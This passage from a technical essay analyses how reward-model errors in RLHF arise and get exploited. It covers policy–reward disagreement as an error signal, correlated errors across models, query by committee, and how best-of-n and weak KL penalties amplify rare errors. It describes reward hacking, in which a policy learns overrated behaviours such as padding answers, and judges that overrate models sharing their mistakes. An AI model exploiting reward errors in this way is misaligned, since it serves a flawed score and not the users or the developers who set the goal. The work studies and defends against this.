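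The reward model is right in most disagreements in both columns because its overall accuracy is higher. This holds however much the errors overlap, since $e_r-b$ is smaller than $e_\pi-b$ whenever $e_r$ is smaller than $e_\pi$. Settling every disagreement in the policy's favour would therefore make the rewards worse.

### Whether agreement is safe

A more accurate policy improves these figures considerably. If it ranked 90% of pairs correctly and its errors were independent of the reward model's, the reward model would be wrong in 75% of disagreements and only 3.6% of agreements. Liu and colleagues assume a base model as capable as GPT-4, and 90% accuracy may seem a modest requirement for such a model.

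But the requirement concerns how well the policy's log-probabilities rank responses, not how well it writes them. By total log-probability, the four chat models that Chen and colleagues tested matched people's choices in only about 41% of AlpacaFarm pairs. If a policy has that accuracy, the reward model is right on 75% of pairs, and their errors are independent, the reward is wrong in 19% of disagreements and 32% of agreements, so disagreement would be a sign that the reward is right. When log-probabilities are averaged per token, the policy's accuracy rises to about 54% and the two figures become 28% and 22%, a difference hardly worth acting on. In general, when errors are independent, the reward is more likely to be wrong in disagreements than in agreements only if the policy ranks more than half the pairs correctly.

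A policy might well do better than this on safety, where the two responses often differ more clearly. The policy in Liu and colleagues' safety experiment was a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 7 of the 19 categories of harm. It is much less capable than GPT-4, though they call it strong, and on most categories its agreement with the reward model gives little reassurance.

They also argue that agreement adds no new harm because the policy already favours the response, but they overlook how much RLHF can amplify that preference. Suppose the reference policy repeats a misconception with probability 0.6 and gives the correct answer with probability 0.4, and the reward model scores the misconception 1 point higher. At $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy repeats the misconception with probability 0.92. Training didn't introduce the misconception, but users would now get the correct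 answer 8% of the time instead of 40%.

### Whether neither model has the knowledge

A simple example supports the claim that disagreement reveals shared ignorance. Suppose that both models guess at random on the same 20% of prompts and are independently right 90% of the time on the rest. They disagree on half of the prompts where they guess, but on only 18% of the others. The guessed prompts therefore make up 41% of all disagreements, about twice their share of the prompts. If the models are right 95% of the time on the rest, the guessed prompts make up 57% of disagreements.

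This works because the two models lack knowledge about the same prompts. In their safety experiment, however, Liu and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned the two models on different harm categories. For a rough idea of the consequences, suppose that every category has equally many prompts, that each model is right 90% of the time on its own categories and performs at chance on the others, and that errors are independent.

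| Which model trained on the category | Categories | How often the models disagree | Share of all disagreements | Reward model wrong when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 18% | 2% | 50% |
| Reward model only | 7 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Policy only | 6 | 50% | 33% | 90% |
| Neither | 5 | 50% | 27% | 50% |

If one model guesses, the two disagree half the time, no matter how much the other has learned. The five categories that neither model trained on are 26% of the categories and produce 27% of the disagreements, so disagreement is almost no help in finding them. It does help find reward errors, since the reward model in this example is wrong on 33% of all prompts but on 48% of those where the two disagree. However, 62% of the errors found through disagreement are in the six categories that only the policy trained on.

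Real models don't guess at random outside their fine-tuning data, and what they learn about one category of harm probably carries over to others. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the fact that, when only one of the two models has learned about a category, their disagreement looks the same whichever model it is.

The strongest conflicts could just as well occur where one model has learned something definite as where both are ignorant. If both models are guessing, their Kendall tau is zero on average, so a strongly negative tau comes either from chance or from systematic opposition. For example, a reward model trained to penalise instructions for violence would systematically disagree with a policy that often writes them. Liu and colleagues hand-picked their four published examples, so we can't tell from them how common shared ignorance is among conflicts.

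Better evidence that one model's probabilities can expose another's mistakes comes from outside RLHF. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one language model answer a question and a second model read the answer. The second model, the verifier, wrote nothing. They recorded only how improbable it found the answer's tokens:

$$\mathrm{CMP}=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\Big),$$

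where $p_v$ is the verifier's probability and $T$ the number of tokens in the answer. To judge this cross-model perplexity, they used the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen right one. A useless signal scores 0.5.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the verifier's surprise had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty. The best highlighted pair was OLMo 7B with Qwen 7B as verifier. OLMo's own uncertainty was no better than chance, at 0.50, while Qwen's surprise scored 0.90. The advantage didn't hold everywhere. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model answering and Qwen 7B verifying, the figures were 0.65 and 0.56. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own uncertainty (0.86) predicted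 its errors better than Qwen's surprise did (0.77).

This supports using the reference policy as a check on the reward model, since a policy's log-probability is the kind of number Gorbett and Jana used. But MMLU is a favourable test, because multiple-choice answers are short and have a fixed form, which removes most of the trouble with wording and length. The signal also works there when the verifier assigns low probability to a wrong answer, usually because it assigns a higher probability to the right one. The verifier then contributes knowledge that the first model lacks. If both models lacked that knowledge, there would be no particular reason for the verifier to assign the wrong answer a low probability.

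Gorbett and Jana found no correlation on MMLU between the AUROC and the difference in the two models' accuracy, and suggest that differences in architecture matter more. But two pairs in which both models came from the same family also did well. The AUROC was 0.84 for a small Qwen model with a larger Qwen as verifier, and 0.82 for the equivalent Llama pair. The check can therefore still be useful within a family, at least when the verifier is much larger.

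### How far models share errors

The table of independent and shared errors doesn't show which column is closer to reality. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured something close to this on two public leaderboards, one with answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and the other with answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. For every pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer.

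| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed on errors at more than the random rate, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. The random rate is easy to exceed, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and a mistake in the answer key would make two correct models look wrong together. But these effects can hardly explain the differences between pairs. On Hugging Face, agreement on errors was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture, with other characteristics held constant. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between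 them.

These figures measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not $b$, the share of questions on which both are wrong. With more than two options, two wrong models can disagree. If they chose wrong answers at random on a four-option question, they would disagree two-thirds of the time, but wrong models on HELM disagreed only 40% of the time. Similarly, when a policy and a reward model each pick the best of eight responses, disagreement can reveal some joint errors that a two-way choice would hide, but fewer than one would expect if the models erred independently.

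Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. This complicates the case for using a strong reference policy, because although a stronger policy makes fewer mistakes, a strong reward model is more likely to share those that remain.

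Both papers studied language models that answer questions. A reward model is trained further on human comparisons, which might be expected to remove the influence of the language model it was built from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They gave 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", to ten leading reward models, six built from Meta's Llama 3 family and four from Google's Gemma 2. They then compared how each model ranked two groups of words used in psychology: agency words, which concern individual achievement (such as "success" and "freedom"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love" and "family").

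When a prompt asked for something good, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. These differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. They were medium-sized, with averages 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's $d$).

Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the log-probabilities of Llama and Gemma language models, including versions without instruction training. They also applied the implicit-reward formula to pairs of models, treating one as the reference for the other. In all 21 combinations of a Gemma and a Llama model, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the implicit reward for moving from Gemma to Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

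The ten public reward models had different training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. When they varied the number of comparisons from a second dataset, it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of the gap. Even then, reward models built from Qwen still differed from the others. Public Llama and Gemma reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also showed a striking gap, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

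If a developer builds both the policy and the reward model from Llama, both will tend to favour "freedom", so their agreement will be weak evidence of what the people who supplied the comparisons wanted. If the policy comes from Gemma instead, it may disagree with the same reward model, but neither model is necessarily ignorant, since "freedom" and "love" are both reasonable answers. The experiments mostly used one-word responses and didn't compare a policy with a reward model on individual responses, so they don't show how many reward errors go unnoticed because the two models share a base. They do make it hard to defend the assumption that two such models make independent errors.

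Liu and colleagues used such a pair. Their reward model was a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from the same family as their policy, and EleutherAI trained the whole family on the same text.

### What committees of similar models can show

The idea of sending disagreements to a teacher is much older than RLHF. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) analysed a learner that chooses which examples to have labelled. The learner keeps track of the version space, which is the set of all rules that fit every label so far. It draws a committee of rules at random from this set, looks for an input that half the committee classifies as positive and half as negative, and asks the teacher for the label.

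Their simplest example is a guessing game. The target is an unknown threshold between 0 and 1, and each label shows whether a chosen number is above or below it. A large committee splits evenly near the middle of the remaining interval, so each label there roughly halves the interval. If the learner then picks a threshold at random from what remains, its expected error rate is a third of the interval's length. After ten labels that is about 0.03%, compared with 5.6% if the numbers are chosen at random.

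Freund, Seung and colleagues later proved in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (1997) that the error falls exponentially with the number of labels for a wider class of problems, provided that each label yields a minimum amount of information on average. Their proof assumes that the labels contain no noise, that one of the candidate rules is exactly right, and that the learner knows the prior probability of each rule.

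Human preferences violate the first of these conditions, and probably the second. A more basic difference is that all members of the committee fit the same labels. If two of them disagree on an example, the existing labels are consistent with both answers, and a label for that example must rule out one of the two members. A policy and a reward model have learned from different data, so their disagreement doesn't show that the existing labels are insufficient. The comparisons may already determine the answer, and the policy may disagree only because it never trained on them. A new label would then repeat what the reward model had already learned.

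Freund and colleagues also show that a learner can go wrong by always choosing the most informative example. Suppose there are two kinds of input, each with its own threshold. A learner could keep asking about the first kind, gain a full bit of information every time, and never improve on the second. Query by committee avoids this by drawing inputs at random and asking about those that cause disagreement. As the first threshold becomes clearer, disagreements about it become rarer, and more of the questions concern the second. When there are more conflicts than the feedback budget allows, Liu and colleagues' algorithm instead keeps the prompts with the highest mean PACS. If one source of conflict, such as length, produced the highest scores, it could use up the whole budget.

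Some later work uses disagreement to estimate how many errors a model makes overall. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers with the same architecture and data, changing only random details such as the order of the examples. The share of new images on which the classifiers disagreed was close to the share that each got wrong. In one set of runs, the disagreement rate was 30.7% and the error rate was 33.7%. When the two classifiers trained on separate halves of the data, the disagreement rate was 35.4% and the error rate was 34.1%.

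Jiang and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal on average if the ensemble of all possible training runs is well calibrated. With two classes, if a fraction $q$ of the runs would put an image in class A, two random runs disagree on it with probability $2q(1-q)$. Calibration means that a fraction $q$ of all such images really are in class A, where a random run errs with probability $1-q$. The remaining fraction $1-q$ are in class B, where it errs with probability $q$. The error rate on these images is therefore $q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q)$, which equals the disagreement rate.

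A disagreement rate can thus measure error without labels, but this doesn't make it good at finding individual errors. If two classifiers in a two-class problem each have error rate $e$ and disagree at rate $e$, the rate $b$ at which both are wrong must be $e/2$. Half of each classifier's errors therefore cause no disagreement, and when the two do disagree, each is wrong half the time. Jiang and colleagues note that many images have more disagreement than error and many others have less, and that these differences happen to cancel out.

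The equality also requires that the two classifiers come from the same training procedure, which a policy and a reward model don't. In the earlier illustration, the policy and the reward model had error rates of 30% and 25% in both cases, but they disagreed on 40% of pairs in one case and 15% in the other.

Calibration can also fail, particularly on unfamiliar data. Jiang and colleagues tested classifiers across photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The equality roughly held for pre-trained networks in most cases but failed in three, including when networks trained on photographs classified sketches. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that an ensemble's calibration gets worse as its members disagree more, which is when a developer most needs the estimate. As Jiang and colleagues acknowledge, checking calibration requires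 labels on the new data, which would let a developer measure the error directly. Kirsch and Gal add that the disagreement rate reflects total uncertainty, so it rises where the right answer is ambiguous as well as where the models lack data.

### Who should judge the disputed cases

When two models disagree and a developer can't tell which is right, someone outside with better information has to decide, whether or not the models share the same ignorance. Even in the less favourable column of the first table, a third of the disputed rewards are wrong, compared with a quarter of all rewards.

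But the judge's errors must differ from the reward model's. Liu and colleagues used a stronger reward model or GPT-4o as the judge because human labels are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues tested using one language model's answers as the key for grading other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. A judge like this could confirm the reward model's error in a case that the policy had correctly flagged.

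Reviewers who see only the disagreements will miss the errors that the policy and the reward model share. Reviewing some agreements too would show how common these errors are. In a random sample of 100 agreed pairs, they would expect to find about 12 reward errors if the models erred independently, as in the first column of that table, and about 24 if most errors were shared.

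## How optimisation turns reward errors into bad behaviour

A reviewer who finds a reward error still doesn't know whether it would have affected the policy during training. Some errors are in the scores of responses that the policy would never have learned to give, while others change its behaviour within a few updates. A developer with little time for review would want to use disagreement between the reward model and the reference policy to find the errors that training exploits.

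### How far a small error can grow

Suppose that 0.1% of the reference policy's answers to a prompt are padded with pages of pointless formatting. Every answer deserves a reward of 0, padded or not, but the reward model gives the padded ones 5. This flaw is hard to detect from the reference policy's answers, because the average error on them is only 0.005 and a developer who read 100 of them would have a 90% chance of seeing no padding.

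To see how much worse this can get, let $e(y)$ be the proxy reward minus the true reward, and let $w(y)=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the density ratio, the factor by which a new policy $\pi$ has changed the probability of $y$. An average over the new policy's responses equals an average over the reference policy's responses with each one weighted by $w$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the weights from the errors:

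$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[w\,|e|\big]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^2]}=\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\;\varepsilon .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the average of $(w-1)^2$ under the reference policy, and since $w$ averages 1, the average of $w^2$ is $1+\chi^2$. A reward model that is accurate on the reference policy's responses is therefore also accurate on a new policy's responses when $\chi^2$ is small.

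In the example, $\varepsilon=\sqrt{0.001\times 25}=0.158$. Best-of-$n$ sampling returns a padded answer whenever at least one of the $n$ samples is padded, which happens with probability $1-0.999^n$. The KL-regularised optimum multiplies the odds of padding by $e^{5/\beta}$.

| Policy | Padded answers | Average error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.16 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.6% | 0.08 | 0.17 |
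| Best-of-1,000 | 63% | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| KL optimum, $\beta=1$ | 13% | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| KL optimum, $\beta=0.5$ | 96% | 4.78 | 4.78 |

The bound is loose under weak optimisation and almost exact under strong optimisation, because a strongly optimised policy puts its extra probability on the answers the reward model gets wrong. Halving the KL coefficient $\beta$ can make a bad behaviour that was occasional appear in nearly every answer.

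A cleverer method can't avoid this in general. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) consider methods that can sample from the reference policy and look up each sample's proxy reward and reference log-probability. They prove that for any such method, and any $C$ from 16 up to the largest value the reference policy permits, there is a case in which the method's true reward is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ below that of some policy with $1+\chi^2\le C$.

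Their result matters for policy–reward disagreement because PACS and Kendall's tau use only the policy's probabilities and the reward scores. On a different prompt, 0.1% of the answers might be refusals that score 5 and deserve it. The probabilities and scores would match those in the padding example, so any measure of disagreement based on them would give the same result for both prompts. A method that makes the rare answers more likely would do well on the refusal prompt and badly on the padding prompt, and a method that makes them less likely would do the reverse. Telling the two prompts apart requires information beyond the probabilities and scores.

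### The path to the optimum

The KL rows of the table describe the best possible policy under the proxy reward, not the policy that a training run of ordinary length would produce. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study how a policy gets there. They analyse a simple policy in which each response has a fixed feature vector $\phi(y)$ and a score called a logit, $\ell(y)$, equal to the inner product of $\phi(y)$ with the trainable parameters. The probability of a response is proportional to $e^{\ell(y)}$. If training follows the exact gradient of the expected proxy reward in very small steps, the logit changes at the rate

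$$\frac{d\ell_t(y)}{dt}=\pi_t(y)A_t(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2+\sum_{z\neq y}\pi_t(z)A_t(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle,$$

where the advantage $A_t(y)$ is the proxy reward of $y$ minus the policy's current average.

A response affects training in proportion to its own probability. Shang and colleagues show that this holds even with exact gradients, which account for every response, so it is not just a result of rare responses seldom being sampled. The sum on the right gives the influence of other responses, which raise the logit of $y$ if they have above-average rewards and features similar to those of $y$.

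We can apply the equation to the example by treating all padded answers as one response, assuming that the other answers are so varied that none has much probability alone, and ignoring similarities between features. Shang and colleagues restrict rewards to between −1 and 1, so the padded answer now scores 1 instead of 5. If $q$ is its probability, the equation gives $dq/dt=q^2(1-q)^2$. Time here corresponds roughly to the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. The probability takes about 905 units of time to rise from 0.1% to 1%, another 95 to reach 10%, and 13 more to reach 50%. A developer would therefore see padding in at most 1% of answers for about nine-tenths of this time, and then it would quickly become common.

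Shang and colleagues prove a general version of the slow start. Suppose the proxy and true rewards differ only on a set of responses $Z$, by at most $\Delta$. They compare a policy trained on the proxy with one trained on the true reward, and measure the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses. This distance stays below $\epsilon$ until time $T$ if

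$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(Z)\le\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\,e^{10B^2T}},$$

where $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector and training starts from the reference policy. On this basis they call reward errors on improbable responses benign.

Because of the exponential, this guarantee is useful only for short runs. In the padding example, with $\Delta=B=1$, it limits the distance to 7% at $T=0.5$ and gives no limit after $T=0.76$. To guarantee a distance below 1% until $T=10$, it would need the padded answers to have a probability below $10^{-45}$. The guarantee is very cautious, since the padding in the example actually stays below 1% until time 905.

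The two analyses are compatible. The density-ratio bound concerns where a policy ends up, however it got there, and a rare error can dominate the optimum. Shang and colleagues' result concerns how long the policy takes to get there, which is a long time when the error is rare. Which analysis describes a project depends on how hard and how long the developer optimises. Best-of-$n$ has no such delay, because it compares finished responses and picks the one with the highest score. With $n=1{,}000$, it returns padding 63% of the time from the start.

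The theory also leaves out features of real training that could shorten the wait. It has no KL penalty, covers a single prompt and assumes fixed features. GRPO also divides rewards by their group's standard deviation. If one of 16 sampled answers is padded and the other 15 have equal scores, the padded one gets an advantage of 3.87, whether the reward model overrates it by 5 points or by 0.1. Only 1.6% of groups would contain a padded answer at first, but each of those groups would strongly reinforce padding.

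### Errors that do no harm

An error can also be harmless if the response's proxy reward is below the policy's average. The response's own term in the logit equation is then negative, which pushes the policy away from it. Shang and colleagues count such errors as benign unless the response was the best one available. For example, giving a poor answer −0.9 when its true reward is −0.5 makes little difference.

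A reward error is beneficial if it speeds up the rise in true reward. Suppose that a common answer is mediocre and a rare one is excellent. With perfectly accurate rewards, the mediocre answer is above average at first and has a high probability, so its logit grows faster than that of the excellent answer. Once the policy puts nearly all its probability on the mediocre answer, the gradient almost vanishes, and the policy takes a long time to move away from it. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer a low score would prevent this delay.

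Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. As the initial probability $p$ of the excellent answer shrinks, the time with accurate rewards grows at least as fast as $p^{-14/13}$, and the time with the erroneous rewards grows no faster than $p^{-1}$. Ignoring constants, these bounds differ by a factor of only about 3 when $p$ is one in a million, though the actual delay may be longer than the proof guarantees. In their simulations, the excellent answer had a reward of 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and the others −1. The policy first concentrated on the mediocre answer and stagnated there, and the stagnation lasted longer when the excellent answer was initially rarer.

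A test with a neural network, Qwen3-1.7B, gave a similar result. The model was trained with GRPO to satisfy two constraints at once, where a constraint might be to start the response with a verb. When the model could already satisfy one constraint much more often than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while giving a reward only for meeting both could teach it both. But in some cases where one constraint started out much easier, the model learned both quickly with the split reward and failed to learn with the all-or-nothing reward.

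The proof doesn't require the top-scoring answer to be good. If that answer is rare and the reward model overrates it, a common, decent answer with a fairly high score would delay the policy's shift towards it in the same way, and the delay would protect users. A developer might then see the policy improve and level off, and stop training before the policy learned to give the overrated answer.

### What happens in each direction of disagreement

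Optimisation acts very differently on the two directions of disagreement, though Liu and colleagues treat both as warning signs. The table below compares the rare, overrated answer with a common answer that the reward model underrates by 5. The last column shows a common answer that it overrates by 5, so the reward model and the reference policy agree. All other answers score 0, and the starting speed is the initial value of $\pi(y)A(y)$.

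| | Rare, overrated | Common, underrated | Common, overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and reward model | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 60% | 60% |
| Best-of-16 | 1.6% | 0.03% | Over 99.9% |
| KL optimum, $\beta=1$ | 13% | 1.0% | 99.6% |
| KL optimum, $\beta=0.5$ | 96% | Under 0.01% | Over 99.9% |
| Starting speed of the logit | +0.005 | −1.2 | +1.2 |

Training acts on the two common answers 240 times faster than on the rare one. An underrated common answer therefore disappears early, and even best-of-16 almost never returns it. Users lose nothing if the other answers are just as good, and may gain if the lost answer was mediocre, but if it was the only correct answer, they lose it almost at once. A reviewer with limited time could reasonably check first for underrated common answers when the planned training is short, and for rare, highly rewarded answers when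 it is long or when the developer will use best-of-$n$ with a large $n$.

The last column is the most worrying for the proposal as a whole, because neither PACS nor tau would flag an error on a common answer. Training exploits such an error immediately, without a long search or a large density ratio. Shang and colleagues add that a bad answer can do harm without having the top score. If it is common, a middling proxy reward is enough to keep the policy from moving to a better answer.

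An error can still be harmful when the response containing it has a low log-probability, since almost any response of several paragraphs has a minute probability. PACS measures the probability of one particular response, but the condition in the proof concerns the total probability of all the responses with errors. One padded answer may have a log-probability of −400, but if the policy often pads its answers, a reward model that overrates padding is wrong about a common kind of response. Training will then often reward padding, and because padded answers share features, reinforcing one makes the others more likely.

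### Testing which errors matter

If some reward errors are harmless, a measure that ignores them should predict the results of RLHF better than plain accuracy does. Shang and colleagues tested this with what they call harm-aware accuracy. Ordinary ranking accuracy counts an error whenever the reward model scores a worse response above the better one. Harm-aware accuracy ignores the error if every worse response scores below the policy's average proxy reward on that prompt. For example, if the better response scores 1 and the worse one 2, the ranking is wrong, but harm-aware accuracy ignores the error if the policy's average is 3.

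They also tried weighting each comparison by the probability of its responses under the initial policy, so that errors on improbable responses would count for less. This almost directly tests whether the reference policy's probabilities indicate which reward errors matter.

Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained each one three times with each of 13 reward models, on prompts from UltraFeedback, using RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. They treated the score from another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, and checked whether more accurate reward models had produced larger gains in that score.

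Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it usually lost less of the possible gain. The improvement was limited, since the rank correlations all stayed below 0.4 and some were negative. Results were similar with a different gold reward model, with a second set of prompts, and when a GPT model judged the responses. Accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark predicted the gains much less well than accuracy on the training prompts.

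Weighting by probability did not consistently help. This is only weak evidence against using the reference policy to pick out harmful errors, because the weights were a weak version of the theory. Shang and colleagues averaged the log-probability over tokens to avoid penalising long responses. As a result, two 100-token responses whose log-probabilities differ by 100 nats differ in weight by a factor of only 2.7, although one is $10^{43}$ times more probable. The weights also apply to single responses rather than kinds of response. The experiment does show that a developer can't reliably improve an accuracy score just by multiplying in the policy's probabilities.

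### When the KL penalty is too weak

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy away from responses that the reward model scores wrongly. In the padding example at $\beta=1$, the optimal policy pads 129 times as often as the reference policy, yet the KL divergence between them is only 0.51 nats. The $\chi^2$ divergence is 16.5. KL grows with the logarithm of the density ratio, so it increases little when a rare response becomes much more common, while $\chi^2$ grows with the ratio itself. Since $\chi^2$ also appears in the error bound, it is the more natural penalty.

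In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) develop this argument into a training method that penalises the sum of the KL and $\chi^2$ divergences. If rewards lie in a range of width $R$, a KL penalty alone lets the optimal policy multiply a response's probability by as much as $e^{R/\beta}$. Adding the $\chi^2$ term lowers this limit to $1+R/\beta$, up to a constant factor. For $R=5$ and $\beta=0.5$, these expressions are about 22,026 and 11. With the added term, the padded answers make up 0.9% of the optimal policy's output instead of 96%.

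The stronger penalty limits good changes as much as bad ones. In an earlier example, the reference policy refused a dangerous request with probability 0.001, and a correct reward lead of 3 raised this to 0.29 at $\beta=0.5$. With the mixed penalty, the optimal policy refuses with probability only 0.005. A developer could lower $\beta$ to get more refusals, but this would also increase padding.

Huang and colleagues argue that the mixed penalty still offers a better compromise. In their example, a decent answer has a reference probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0.5. A worthless answer has a reference probability of $1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, so the data may well not include it. The reward model wrongly assigns it a reward of 1. With a weak KL penalty, the policy produces the worthless answer too often, and with a strong one it stays too close to the reference policy.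 For $n=1{,}000$, the KL-regularised policy falls about 0.03 short of the decent answer's reward even with the best choice of $\beta$, while the shortfall with the mixed penalty is about 0.003. They also construct a more complex example in which no choice of $\beta$ makes the KL penalty work well.

Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. To compare the two, they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4o judge the summaries against a baseline. The table gives some of the win rates.

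| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO held up under weak regularisation and long training, where DPO collapsed. But the same $\beta$ means a stronger penalty in χPO, which adds the $\chi^2$ term to the KL term, so part of the difference at 0.005 is simply that DPO had less restraint. At each method's best setting the win rates were within a point of each other, well inside the noise. The gain is in robustness to a badly chosen setting, which is worth having when a developer can't measure the true reward.

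The later paper on best-of-$n$ by Huang and colleagues applies the same $\chi^2$ penalty without training, by accepting or rejecting samples from the reference policy. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with an OpenAssistant reward model. As $n$ grew, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-$n$ rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With the penalty, the proxy reward eventually stopped rising and accuracy did not fall.

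A KL penalty can fail more completely if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a proxy reward equal to true quality plus a heavy-tailed error, one whose probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential. They construct a policy that behaves like the reference policy except that it produces responses with rewards above $t$ with probability $c/t$. This raises the average proxy reward by at least about $c$, while the KL divergence from the reference policy shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

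For instance, suppose the reference policy's responses exceed a reward of $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. With $c=5$ and $t=10{,}000$, the new policy gives such a response once in every 2,000. Its average reward rises by more than 5, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only 0.01 nats. If the probability fell as $e^{-t}$ instead, the same gain would require a divergence of about 5 nats for any large $t$. In the heavy-tailed case, the extra reward can be pure error, so the policy can have an extremely high score and be no more useful than before.

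Kwa and colleagues leave open whether a different penalty would prevent this. The density-ratio bound suggests that a $\chi^2$ penalty would when the error has finite variance, as it does here, because a policy with a small enough $\chi^2$ can't change the average error by much. The policy 0.01 nats away has a $\chi^2$ of about 250,000.

Their measurements give some reassurance about existing reward models. They used reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters to score 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. The rewards for Llama's text looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. Only the larger reward model's scores for random tokens left it unclear whether the distribution was heavy-tailed. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the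 chat model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

That sequence would count as an extreme conflict under PACS because its log-probability is so far below that of ordinary text. But its reward is only about 2 to 3 points above average, which at $\beta=0.1$ adds fewer than 30 nats to its log-probability, so the KL penalty makes it harmless. The padded answers need a reward lead of only 5, because their reference log-probability is about −7. A very low reference probability can therefore make a conflict more extreme under PACS even though it makes the optimised policy less likely to produce the sequence.

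Optimisation can also fail when the reward model's error is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true quality rise without bound. Overoptimisation should not occur under these conditions, but Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent in practice. They give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre responses have any error. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses that happen to have large positive errors, and selecting for ever higher scores leaves average quality where it started.

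## Whether failures appear where the policy has left familiar responses

If reward models fail mainly on unfamiliar text, a policy's answers should get worse as training moves it away from the reference policy. Several groups have looked for this pattern in training runs, and most measured distance, meaning how far the trained policy or its responses had moved from the reference policy. Disagreement also depends on the reward. If a response is improbable under the reference policy and gets a low reward, it is distant, but the two models agree about it.

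### The gold reward as the policy moves away

Most later work starts from the measurements that Gao and colleagues published in 2022. They optimised a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each of their proxies and tracked the gold reward. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the change in gold reward followed one curve for best-of-$n$ sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

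$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

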